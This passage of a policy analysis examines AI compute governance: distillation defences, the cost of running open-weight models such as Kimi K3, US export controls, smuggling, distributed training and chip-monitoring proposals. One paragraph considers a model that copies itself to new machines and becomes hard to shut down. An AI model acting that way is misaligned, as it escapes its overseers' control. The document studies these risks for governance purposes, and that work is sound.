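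In October, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new defences had cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90% to 99%, though Anthropic can count only the collection it detects. The remaining data might also still be useful. A 99% cut to Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would leave 2 to 6 billion tokens, about as much as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

The best evidence that the defences matter is a delay at Z.ai. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 November carried by The Business Times, says the company missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. New American limits on overseas computing could delay GLM-5.5 further, and could also delay Moonshot's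 next model. Z.ai did not immediately comment.

One anonymous source who says "partly" can't establish how much of the delay the safeguards caused, although the timing fits Anthropic's report. Three days earlier, Z.ai had released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large. If so, the company had ways to improve its models besides distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories distil because they lack data, and that China's large technology companies depend on distillation much less. If that is right, better safeguards would hurt a company like Z.ai more than one like Alibaba, though the agencies have since accused Alibaba as well.

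Closing access also can't undo earlier copying. A developer that has saved a closed model's answers can train every later model on them. Owners of good teacher models have to act together, because a distiller can switch to whichever one is least protected.

### When anyone can download the teacher

None of these defences work when the teacher is an open-weight model. Its users can read the full reasoning, ask as many questions as their hardware allows and obtain the token probabilities that developers of closed models withhold. The developer can't identify these users or alter the answers they get. GPT-oss-20b, one of the teachers that the US agencies list for Moonshot, is an open-weight model from OpenAI.

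Strong open-weight models are now available as teachers. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, ranked third on a broad index at its release, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). It beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. Lambert thinks that models like this remove the need to query Claude or GPT, and that open models may be easier to learn from because developers can modify them.

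A closed model's owner can therefore delay copying only until some developer releases an open-weight model with the same ability. For hacking ability, that takes roughly four to seven months, going by the lags measured for 2026. Stronger defences at Anthropic and OpenAI would lengthen the delay for everyone who relies on open-weight models if the developers of those models depend on distilling closed ones, as the US agencies believe, but would make little difference if they depend on it as little as Lambert believes.

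Distilling an open-weight model can move its abilities into models that need far less hardware, but it can't give a student abilities that only closed models have. R1's 7-billion-weight student has about a hundredth as many weights as R1, but it scored higher on AIME 2024 than OpenAI's o1-preview had a few months before.

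## What it takes to run a model once its weights are public

Running a downloaded model takes far less hardware than training it did. Barnett contrasts the 10,000 or 100,000 chips needed for training with the few needed for use, and the difference is mostly due to the amount of text processed. A training run has to process tens of trillions of tokens within a few months, while a user only needs the tokens for their own task. A small machine can handle those at a reasonable speed if its memory can hold the weights.

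Training a model also takes more memory than running it. Training needs about 16 bytes per weight, while a finished model can run on weights rounded to four bits, or half a byte. For a model with 2.8 trillion weights, training takes about 45 terabytes and running it takes about 1.4 terabytes.

### What one server can run

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, it called the 2.8-trillion-weight model the world's largest open-weight system, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same size. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that it scored 55 on a broad index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. It did less well in real use, coming 13th in a ranking based on more than 17,500 working sessions, according to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026).

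K3 is a mixture of experts and uses only 104 billion weights for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. That saves computation but not memory, because the next token may use any of the other weights. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out chips, puts the weights at 1,561 gigabytes (GB). Barnett's figure of about a terabyte for the largest open-weight models is now too low, and the extra half-terabyte makes K3 too large for most single servers.

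| Hardware | Memory | Holds Kimi K3? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s (one server) | 640 GB | No |
| 8 H200s (one server) | 1,128 GB | No |
| 8 B200s (one server) | 1,536 GB | No, 25 GB short |
| 8 B300s (one server) | 2,304 GB | Yes |
| 16 H200s (two servers) | 2,256 GB | Yes |
| 32 H100s (four servers) | 2,560 GB | Yes |

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a program for running models, describes K3 as barely fitting on eight B300s, although the table leaves over 700 GB free. The program needs spare memory for its record of each conversation, which can be up to a million tokens long.

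Renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour on 24 November 2026, according to an index quoted by Stan (2026) in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. At that price, a server with eight of them costs about $58 an hour, or $1,380 a day. Prices vary a lot between indices and over time. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 four days later, or $87 an hour for the server. A year earlier, the index Stan quotes stood at $4.55, or $36 for the server. Buying a B300 server costs up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen, according to Stan, which is enough to rent one for almost seven years at $1,380 a day.

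Spheron ran K3.1 Pro on one B300 server and measured 2,073 tokens a second across 64 simultaneous requests. That is about 180 million tokens a day, and at the November rent each million costs roughly $7.70. Moonshot charges $10 per million tokens of output, so a private server can be as cheap as the official service, and Moonshot can't see what the server's user asks or cut them off. The saving depends on keeping the server busy, since it costs the same per hour with one request as with 64.

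Older chips do much worse. Spheron cites a test in which 32 H100s produced 14 tokens a second across four requests. At Spheron's price of $70 an hour for such a cluster, a million tokens would cost about $1,400. H100s have to convert 4-bit weights before calculating with them, and in this setup they had little memory left for conversations. The test chips also had slower connections than the ones Spheron prices, so the cost estimate may be too high. Even so, withholding the newest chips would make the largest models far more expensive to run. It would not stop a patient user, because 14 tokens a second adds up to about twelve novels' worth of text a day.

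### What many copies cost

One server running a single copy of the weights can do the work of dozens of people, because it answers 64 requests at a time. Doing the work of many more people soon requires a data centre. The table assumes Spheron's measured speed and the November rental price.

| Simultaneous requests | Servers | B300 chips | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 8 | $0.5 million |
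| 1,000 | 16 | 128 | $8 million |
| 10,000 | 157 | 1,256 | $79 million |
| 1,000,000 | 15,625 | 125,000 | $7.9 billion |

Only the largest companies and governments could pay for the last row. Serving each user faster also costs more, because each chip then processes fewer tokens in total. In tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, each B300 processed 7,855 tokens a second (including the text it read) when every user received 30 a second, but only 2,027 when every user received 200 (*Running Kimi K3 on B300*).

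Published methods make both training and inference more efficient. vLLM's developers raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on the same 16 chips. They used a small helper model that predicts the next few tokens, which K3 then checks in one pass. Anyone can download the helper model, so people with few chips benefit as much as the companies with the most.

### What longer thinking buys

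A user can also use more compute on a single problem by letting the model reason longer or try many times. K3 has three settings for how much it reasons. Longer reasoning eventually stops helping, as Muennighoff and colleagues found with s1.

If a program can recognise a success, as in reinforcement learning, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt works. An attempt that takes 100,000 tokens would cost about $0.77 on the B300 server.

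| Attempts | Success if *p* = 1% | Success if *p* = 0.01% | Time on one server | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 1.3 hours | $77 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 13 hours | $770 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 5.6 days | $7,700 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 8 weeks | $77,000 |

Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 helps a lot on the easier problem, but further attempts add almost nothing. The first thousand attempts achieve little on the harder problem, where the big gains come later. A stronger model has a higher *p*, so extra training can greatly reduce the amount of inference its user needs.

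By these figures, having few chips is less of a limit than the scarcity argument suggests, because one rented server can make 10,000 attempts in under a week. But the figures overstate what a server can do. Attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, so later ones add less than the formula implies, and real tasks involve reading long documents as well as writing. A developer with a thousand servers could finish the work in the last row in under two hours instead of eight weeks. That speed matters when an attacker has to exploit a software flaw before users install the fix, but much less when the problem will still be there in two months.

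Extra attempts help far less if there is no way to check them. The user can take the most common answer, but if the model gives the right answer, say, 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts only make the user more likely to choose the wrong one. Attack software is easier to check automatically than a biological procedure, so a large inference budget should help more with hacking than with biological weapons, as should reinforcement learning.

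Barnett concedes that if dangerous abilities require a lot of inference, they may be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitor. He does not estimate how much inference they would require.

### Harms from one copy and harms from many

Scarce inference compute limits some harms much more than others. If a model can guide someone through the key steps of making a biological weapon, a single conversation may be enough, and running a thousand more copies of the model adds little. The same applies to exploiting a flaw in one important computer system or defrauding one company.

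Other harms, such as attacking thousands of networks at once or watching a whole population, grow with the amount of inference. A government using K3 to read 5,000 tokens a day from each of a billion people would need about 10^24 FLOP a day, at two FLOP per active weight per token. That is roughly 30,000 H100s running continuously. A model with 3 billion active weights would need fewer than 900. Scarce chips would thus restrict such surveillance only if it needed a large model, and sorting messages by topic probably doesn't.

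AI research also benefits from running many copies of a model. Barnett worries especially about models that can do this research, because inference alone could then drive rapid progress in algorithms. One server would run a few dozen AI researchers, while a leading developer could run many thousands and still have chips left for experiments.

A model that could copy itself to new machines might turn the first kind of harm into the second. Barnett thinks a dangerous system of this kind could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down. But each copy of a model of K3's size would need a server costing about $58 an hour, so the supply of suitable servers would limit its spread. That supply would not limit a model that fits on a laptop.

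### Ability in small models

In the RAND position paper *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) argues that rules based on large amounts of compute miss a growing danger from models with fewer than 30 billion weights. At four bits per weight, a 30-billion-weight model takes up about 15 GB, which fits on many consumer devices.

Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and averaged six tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. For each score, he tracked the 25th percentile of size among the models that had reached it at each date. By this measure, the size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. He found similar trends on the individual tests.

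He then estimated the compute behind disinformation, targeted phishing emails, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. He based each campaign on a real case, divided it into pieces of text, images and audio, and measured how much work each piece took on a V100, an old NVIDIA data-centre chip. He varied uncertain quantities, such as the length of a post, to get a range. Ten V100s would be enough for the upper estimate for every campaign, and they cost thousands of dollars second-hand. One simulated campaign matched the scale of a documented network of automated accounts that published roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts around the Brexit vote.

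The compute estimates are convincing for what they measure, since 100,000 short posts is very little text for any modern chip to generate. They don't show that small models would do the job well. Puri accepts that this is not fully proven and relies on other studies. In one, open models with as few as 7 billion weights were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people recognised deepfake faces only about 60% of the time. But people carried out the historical campaigns without such models, so the estimates mostly show that AI makes familiar harms cheaper. Puri also says an attacker might design a deadly pathogen with minimal compute, but he did not simulate that.

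The tenfold fall in size is also weaker evidence than it looks. The best model on the leaderboard scored only 52%, so 35% was a modest target, and developers may have tuned small models to the tests. The sources Puri consulted suggest that his data end around May 2025. If the trend continued and applied to the strongest models, an ability that now takes K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fit into 30 billion within about two years, but that is a big extrapolation. The results for R1's students also suggest that the size needed may fall more slowly for abilities that depend on a lot of specialised knowledge, such as those in biology.

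Z.ai says its GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, matches much larger models. If that is right, a model nearly as capable as the best open-weight models may already fit on one server of H100s, and people would not have to wait for one that runs on a laptop.

### Where governments could control inference

Barnett writes that to contain a dangerous model, governments would have to detect prohibited work or verify that chips run only approved models. Both are plausible in large data centres. A customer who wants 10,000 simultaneous requests to K3 needs more than 1,200 B300s and about $79 million a year. The owner of the chips can notice an order that large and refuse it. The US government has begun to require licences from some foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

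Single servers are much harder to control. A rental company may check who its customers are, but an order for eight chips looks like thousands of legitimate ones. Puri also measured ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems, and found that it took more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit strict enough to stop those campaigns would stop much business and research too. People who own their chips don't need a rental company. The $3.4 million price in Shenzhen would deter a hobbyist, but not a government or a rich criminal group.

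The strictest proposal, the draft treaty, sets its limit at 16 H100s, a number chosen with training in mind. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and mainly adds memory, so a cluster of 16 H200s would be just within that limit. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026) gives instructions for running K3 on exactly that many. If someone released a dangerous model of K3's size, anyone with 16 H200s could run it without declaring the chips, even under this treaty.

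Governments could cap memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 GB, so a cap at that level would keep K3 off undeclared clusters. But a model with 750 billion weights needs only about 375 GB at four bits per weight. To exclude it, governments would have to track individual servers with as few as five H100s. They would have to lower the cap again if further progress made models smaller.

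## How well chips can be controlled in practice

To keep a downloaded model of 750 billion weights off undeclared hardware, a government would have to track individual servers, and none does. The most developed chip controls in force are American export rules, which aim mainly to hold back China. The newest limit on rented computing power starts at roughly 760 H100s.

### From the first controls to the H200 sales

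The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a long trend towards stricter rules, "albeit in fits and starts".

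The US government has repeatedly reversed its export controls. It abandoned the worldwide licensing rule of January 2025 without enforcing it. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates, but in November it suspended the change for a year. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs that suspension until 10 January 2027.

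In January 2026 BIS loosened the controls on the chips themselves. Until then, its default was to refuse a licence to export chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026), it now reviews applications case by case, provided the exporter meets certain conditions. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses them remotely.

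BIS classifies chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). The H200 has the same TPP, well below the January rule's ceiling of 21,000. If American customers bought a million H200s (a hypothetical figure), Chinese customers could in principle buy 500,000, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about six days.

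### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy NVIDIA's best chips could also rent them in Malaysia, because BIS's export rules did not cover selling computing time over the internet. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided this in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work and data as one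 system. Data centres already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will judge applications case by case, and it exempts the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk there that buyers will pass the chips on. Shipments to American-owned companies in those countries don't need a licence if the exporter reports them.

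At the same time, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed the control on model weights that it had introduced in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). That control covered only certain advanced models with private weights, so it would not have affected open-weight models. Without it, American export policy relies on hardware controls. BIS can refuse to let a Chinese company rent 1,000 chips, but it no longer has a rule written to stop an American company from sending a private model's weights abroad.

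### What the limit allows

Twelve million TPP divided by 15,800 is about 760 H100s. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), from a German site on AI, gives almost the same figure, 750, and puts the limit at about 330 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. At 40% of peak speed, the H100s would perform:

760 × 1.26 × 10^22 ≈ 10^25 FLOP per year

The table shows how long some training jobs would take on that many chips.

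| Job | Training compute | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning stage of DeepSeek's R1 | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 8 days |
| DeepSeek's V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 months |
| A model with Kimi K3's active weights, trained on 18 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 14 months |
| A run of 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10 years |

The Kimi K3 estimate assumes the same number of training tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen2.5, and training on more tokens would take proportionally longer. The limit would seriously slow a developer that wanted to pre-train a leading model on rented chips, but it would still allow plenty of fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning on the scale of R1. Comparison with the best American models is harder because Anthropic has given only an upper bound of 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 Claude models, so training one of them on these chips might take one year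 or nearly ten.

Better methods will weaken this limit too. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, a job that takes ten years on 760 H100s today would take about 14 months on the same chips by late 2028.

### Signs that the shortage matters

Moonshot has been releasing a major model about every six months. Anonymous sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that the company expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. KIberblick calculates that Kimi K4 would then not appear until mid-2027, and cites a report by The Information that NVIDIA chips outside China were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

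These are second-hand accounts of a company's forecast, made a week after the rule took effect. A longer interval between models would also slow Moonshot less if each new model were a bigger improvement. If the improvements stayed the same size, Moonshot would progress half as fast and, after two years, be a year behind where it would otherwise have been.

Chinese chips don't yet make up for the loss. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among China's largest AI data centres. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much electrical power the buildings could supply to computers, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate was equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is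 about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Huawei's total output shows a similar gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and NVIDIA about 6 million. Huawei's newest chip has roughly a seventh of the speed of NVIDIA's B300, so the computing power Huawei produces will be about 1/25 of NVIDIA's. They expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030. Export controls are a large part of the reason, because they keep Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, from getting the machines that print the densest chips.

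Chinese developers can't get as many of these weaker chips as they need either. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off selling them abroad. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) says that DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs.

Even a small share of the world's compute can be a lot. At 40% of peak speed, the Horinger site could perform 10^26 FLOP in 36 days, or in 80 days if its capacity is at the bottom of the estimated range. Huawei's chips may run at less than 40%, and the site probably has many users. But if 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a dangerous model, China probably has the hardware to train one without NVIDIA. A shortage would then limit how many such models Chinese developers could train, how many experiments they could run first and how many people could use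 the models.

### Ways around the controls

People can smuggle chips, rent them through someone else, make their own or divide the work among several sites.

The best-known suspected case of smuggling involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says American authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced NVIDIA chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, but NVIDIA did not put Megaspeed on its no-sell list until June 2025. The American criminal investigation is still open, and nobody has proved the allegation in court.

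It is hard to tell how many chips smugglers move. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an assessment that diversion has been relatively small. The high grey-market price of B300 servers in Shenzhen suggests that some chips get through, but not nearly enough to meet demand.

Inspectors may find it even harder to notice a hidden user, because the chips stay where the paperwork says they are. A caption in The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran NVIDIA chips in a Malaysian data centre on behalf of Alibaba. The November rule covers such indirect access and requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers. But the rule depends on what the exporter knows, so a customer who hides its owner well enough may still get around it.

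Controls may also encourage a rival to build its own supply. Ansari describes a game-theoretic study in which very strict export rules sped up the other country's innovation, while lax ones let evasion continue. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, perhaps by 2027. Once Chinese developers have adapted their software to Huawei's chips, the United States will have less leverage over them.

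Training across several sites could undermine any limit on the size of a single data centre. Developers normally connect their chips with very fast links because the chips exchange updates constantly. Newer methods let each site work for longer between updates. Ansari reports that start-ups have used these methods to train models with up to 10 billion weights across continents, over ordinary internet connections. One project, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates once every 38 minutes.

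A rough calculation shows why this works. If each update takes two bytes per weight, an update to a 10-billion-weight model is 20 GB. Sending that every 38 minutes needs a connection of about 70 megabits per second, which many homes have. A model with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would need about 20 gigabits per second, which is feasible between data centres.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. In the simplest version of the method, each site has to hold the whole model. Training a model of K3's size requires 45 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 560 H100s. Hobbyists could not contribute much to such a run, but a company could rent 760 H100s in each of ten data centres. If dividing the work caused no loss of efficiency, the company could complete 10^26 FLOP in just over a year. BIS might count the data centres as linked, since its definition includes digital links, but it would first have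 to discover that they were training the same model.

Nobody has shown that this method works for the strongest models. K3 has 280 times as many weights as the start-ups' largest model, and Ansari says it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the leading developers.

### What monitoring could add

Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor chips, verify how people use them or enforce limits, and rates how close each is to working. The table gives some examples.

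| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, inspections of data centres, cutting off cloud customers |
| Needs engineering work | Identity checks on cloud customers, location checks by software, a registry of chips |
| Needs research | Secure FLOP counters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Large training runs that start only with several governments' cryptographic approval |

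Location checks look like the best value. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 km away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was still in the region and not in China. The H100 already has secure hardware that could send such replies, and Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Some US senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips. Location checks would make smuggling harder, but they would not reveal that someone in Beijing was remotely using a chip in Malaysia.

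Cloud companies are better placed to notice remote users. Software that analyzes power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. A customer can also split the work among companies. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which someone hides the training of BLOOM, an older language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Unless the companies shared their records, each would see only a customer using a modest amount of computing power.

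The most useful device for enforcing a treaty would be a counter on the chip that records every operation and that the owner can't alter. H100s already count their operations, but NVIDIA designed the counters to find faults, and owners can access them through the chip's firmware. A secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would be about another four years before enough chips had one.

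If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, it will fall about 420-fold over those five and a half years. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take 2.4 × 10^23, which 16 hidden H100s could perform in 14 months. Secure counters might arrive in time to control the abilities that the largest training runs can produce by then, but probably too late to control those that need 10^26 FLOP now.

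Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a more ambitious device. Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant case with a second processor, which would check what the chip does and could enforce agreed rules. An international body would oversee the factories, keep a registry of chips and test a random sample of finished devices. If it tested one in every 1,000, the chance of catching at least one of *n* sabotaged devices would be 1 − 0.999^*n*. This is 99% for 5,000 devices and 63% for 1,000, but only 10% for 100.

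The scheme would therefore be much better at catching a state that sabotaged thousands of chips than at catching a group that needed a few dozen. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious people could probably still get small amounts of unregistered compute, but argue that this would not stop the scheme from governing the most powerful models. They also warn that someone could stockpile chips made without the device, and that stealing a powerful model from the protected system might require breaking into only one chip.

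*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining registries and export controls with chips that stop at a set number of FLOP or need a licence to keep working. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready, especially those that require hardware changes.

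Remote off-switches also raise a political problem, because they would give whoever controls the licences power over other countries' computing. The United States could require off-switches on chips that American companies design, but Huawei would have little reason to install them unless China agreed to a treaty.

### Rival states and small groups

Export controls can slow a state such as China even if some chips get through, because competing with the leading American companies takes hundreds of thousands of chips and the controls can block a large share of them. However, a state can make its own chips, protect smugglers and hide large clusters from inspectors.

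A small group can do none of this, but American export rules barely affect it. The November limit on rented compute depends on where a customer's parent company is headquartered, so a criminal group with a front company in Europe could rent 10,000 H100s without reaching the limit, if it could pay and the cloud company did not become suspicious. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, had required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers.

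For now, price is the main obstacle. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, which rules out nearly every group except states and large companies. If better methods cut the compute needed 100-fold, the same ability would cost $1.4 million to train and need only about 80 chips for a year. To stop small groups from doing that, a government would have to check ordinary cloud customers everywhere, since a limit of 760 chips for Chinese companies would be irrelevant.

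### Whether governments can get chips back

Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, not impossible. How difficult depends on how the user got them.

Rented chips are the easiest to take back, because the owner can end the contract and keep the hardware. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The government's legal position is weaker where data centres bought their chips before the rule, and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about those earlier arrangements contestable. Cutting off a customer also doesn't remove the models it has already trained. The United States can now deny Moonshot the NVIDIA chips abroad that may have been crucial to Kimi K3, but anyone can still download the model.

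BIS has much less power over chips once they are sold. It can refuse licences for more H200s, but those already in China have no remote off-switch. Police can seize smuggled chips once they find them, but the Megaspeed case suggests that this may take years even in friendly countries. American officials can't search a data centre in China without the Chinese government's consent.

Hidden chips become more useful over time. Some wear out, but published methods let the rest do more. Suppose that each year a tenth of the chips fail (an invented rate) and the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold. The stock's effective compute would still grow 2.7-fold a year. If a government took two years to find a cluster of 1,000 H100s, the cluster would by then be equivalent to about 7,300.
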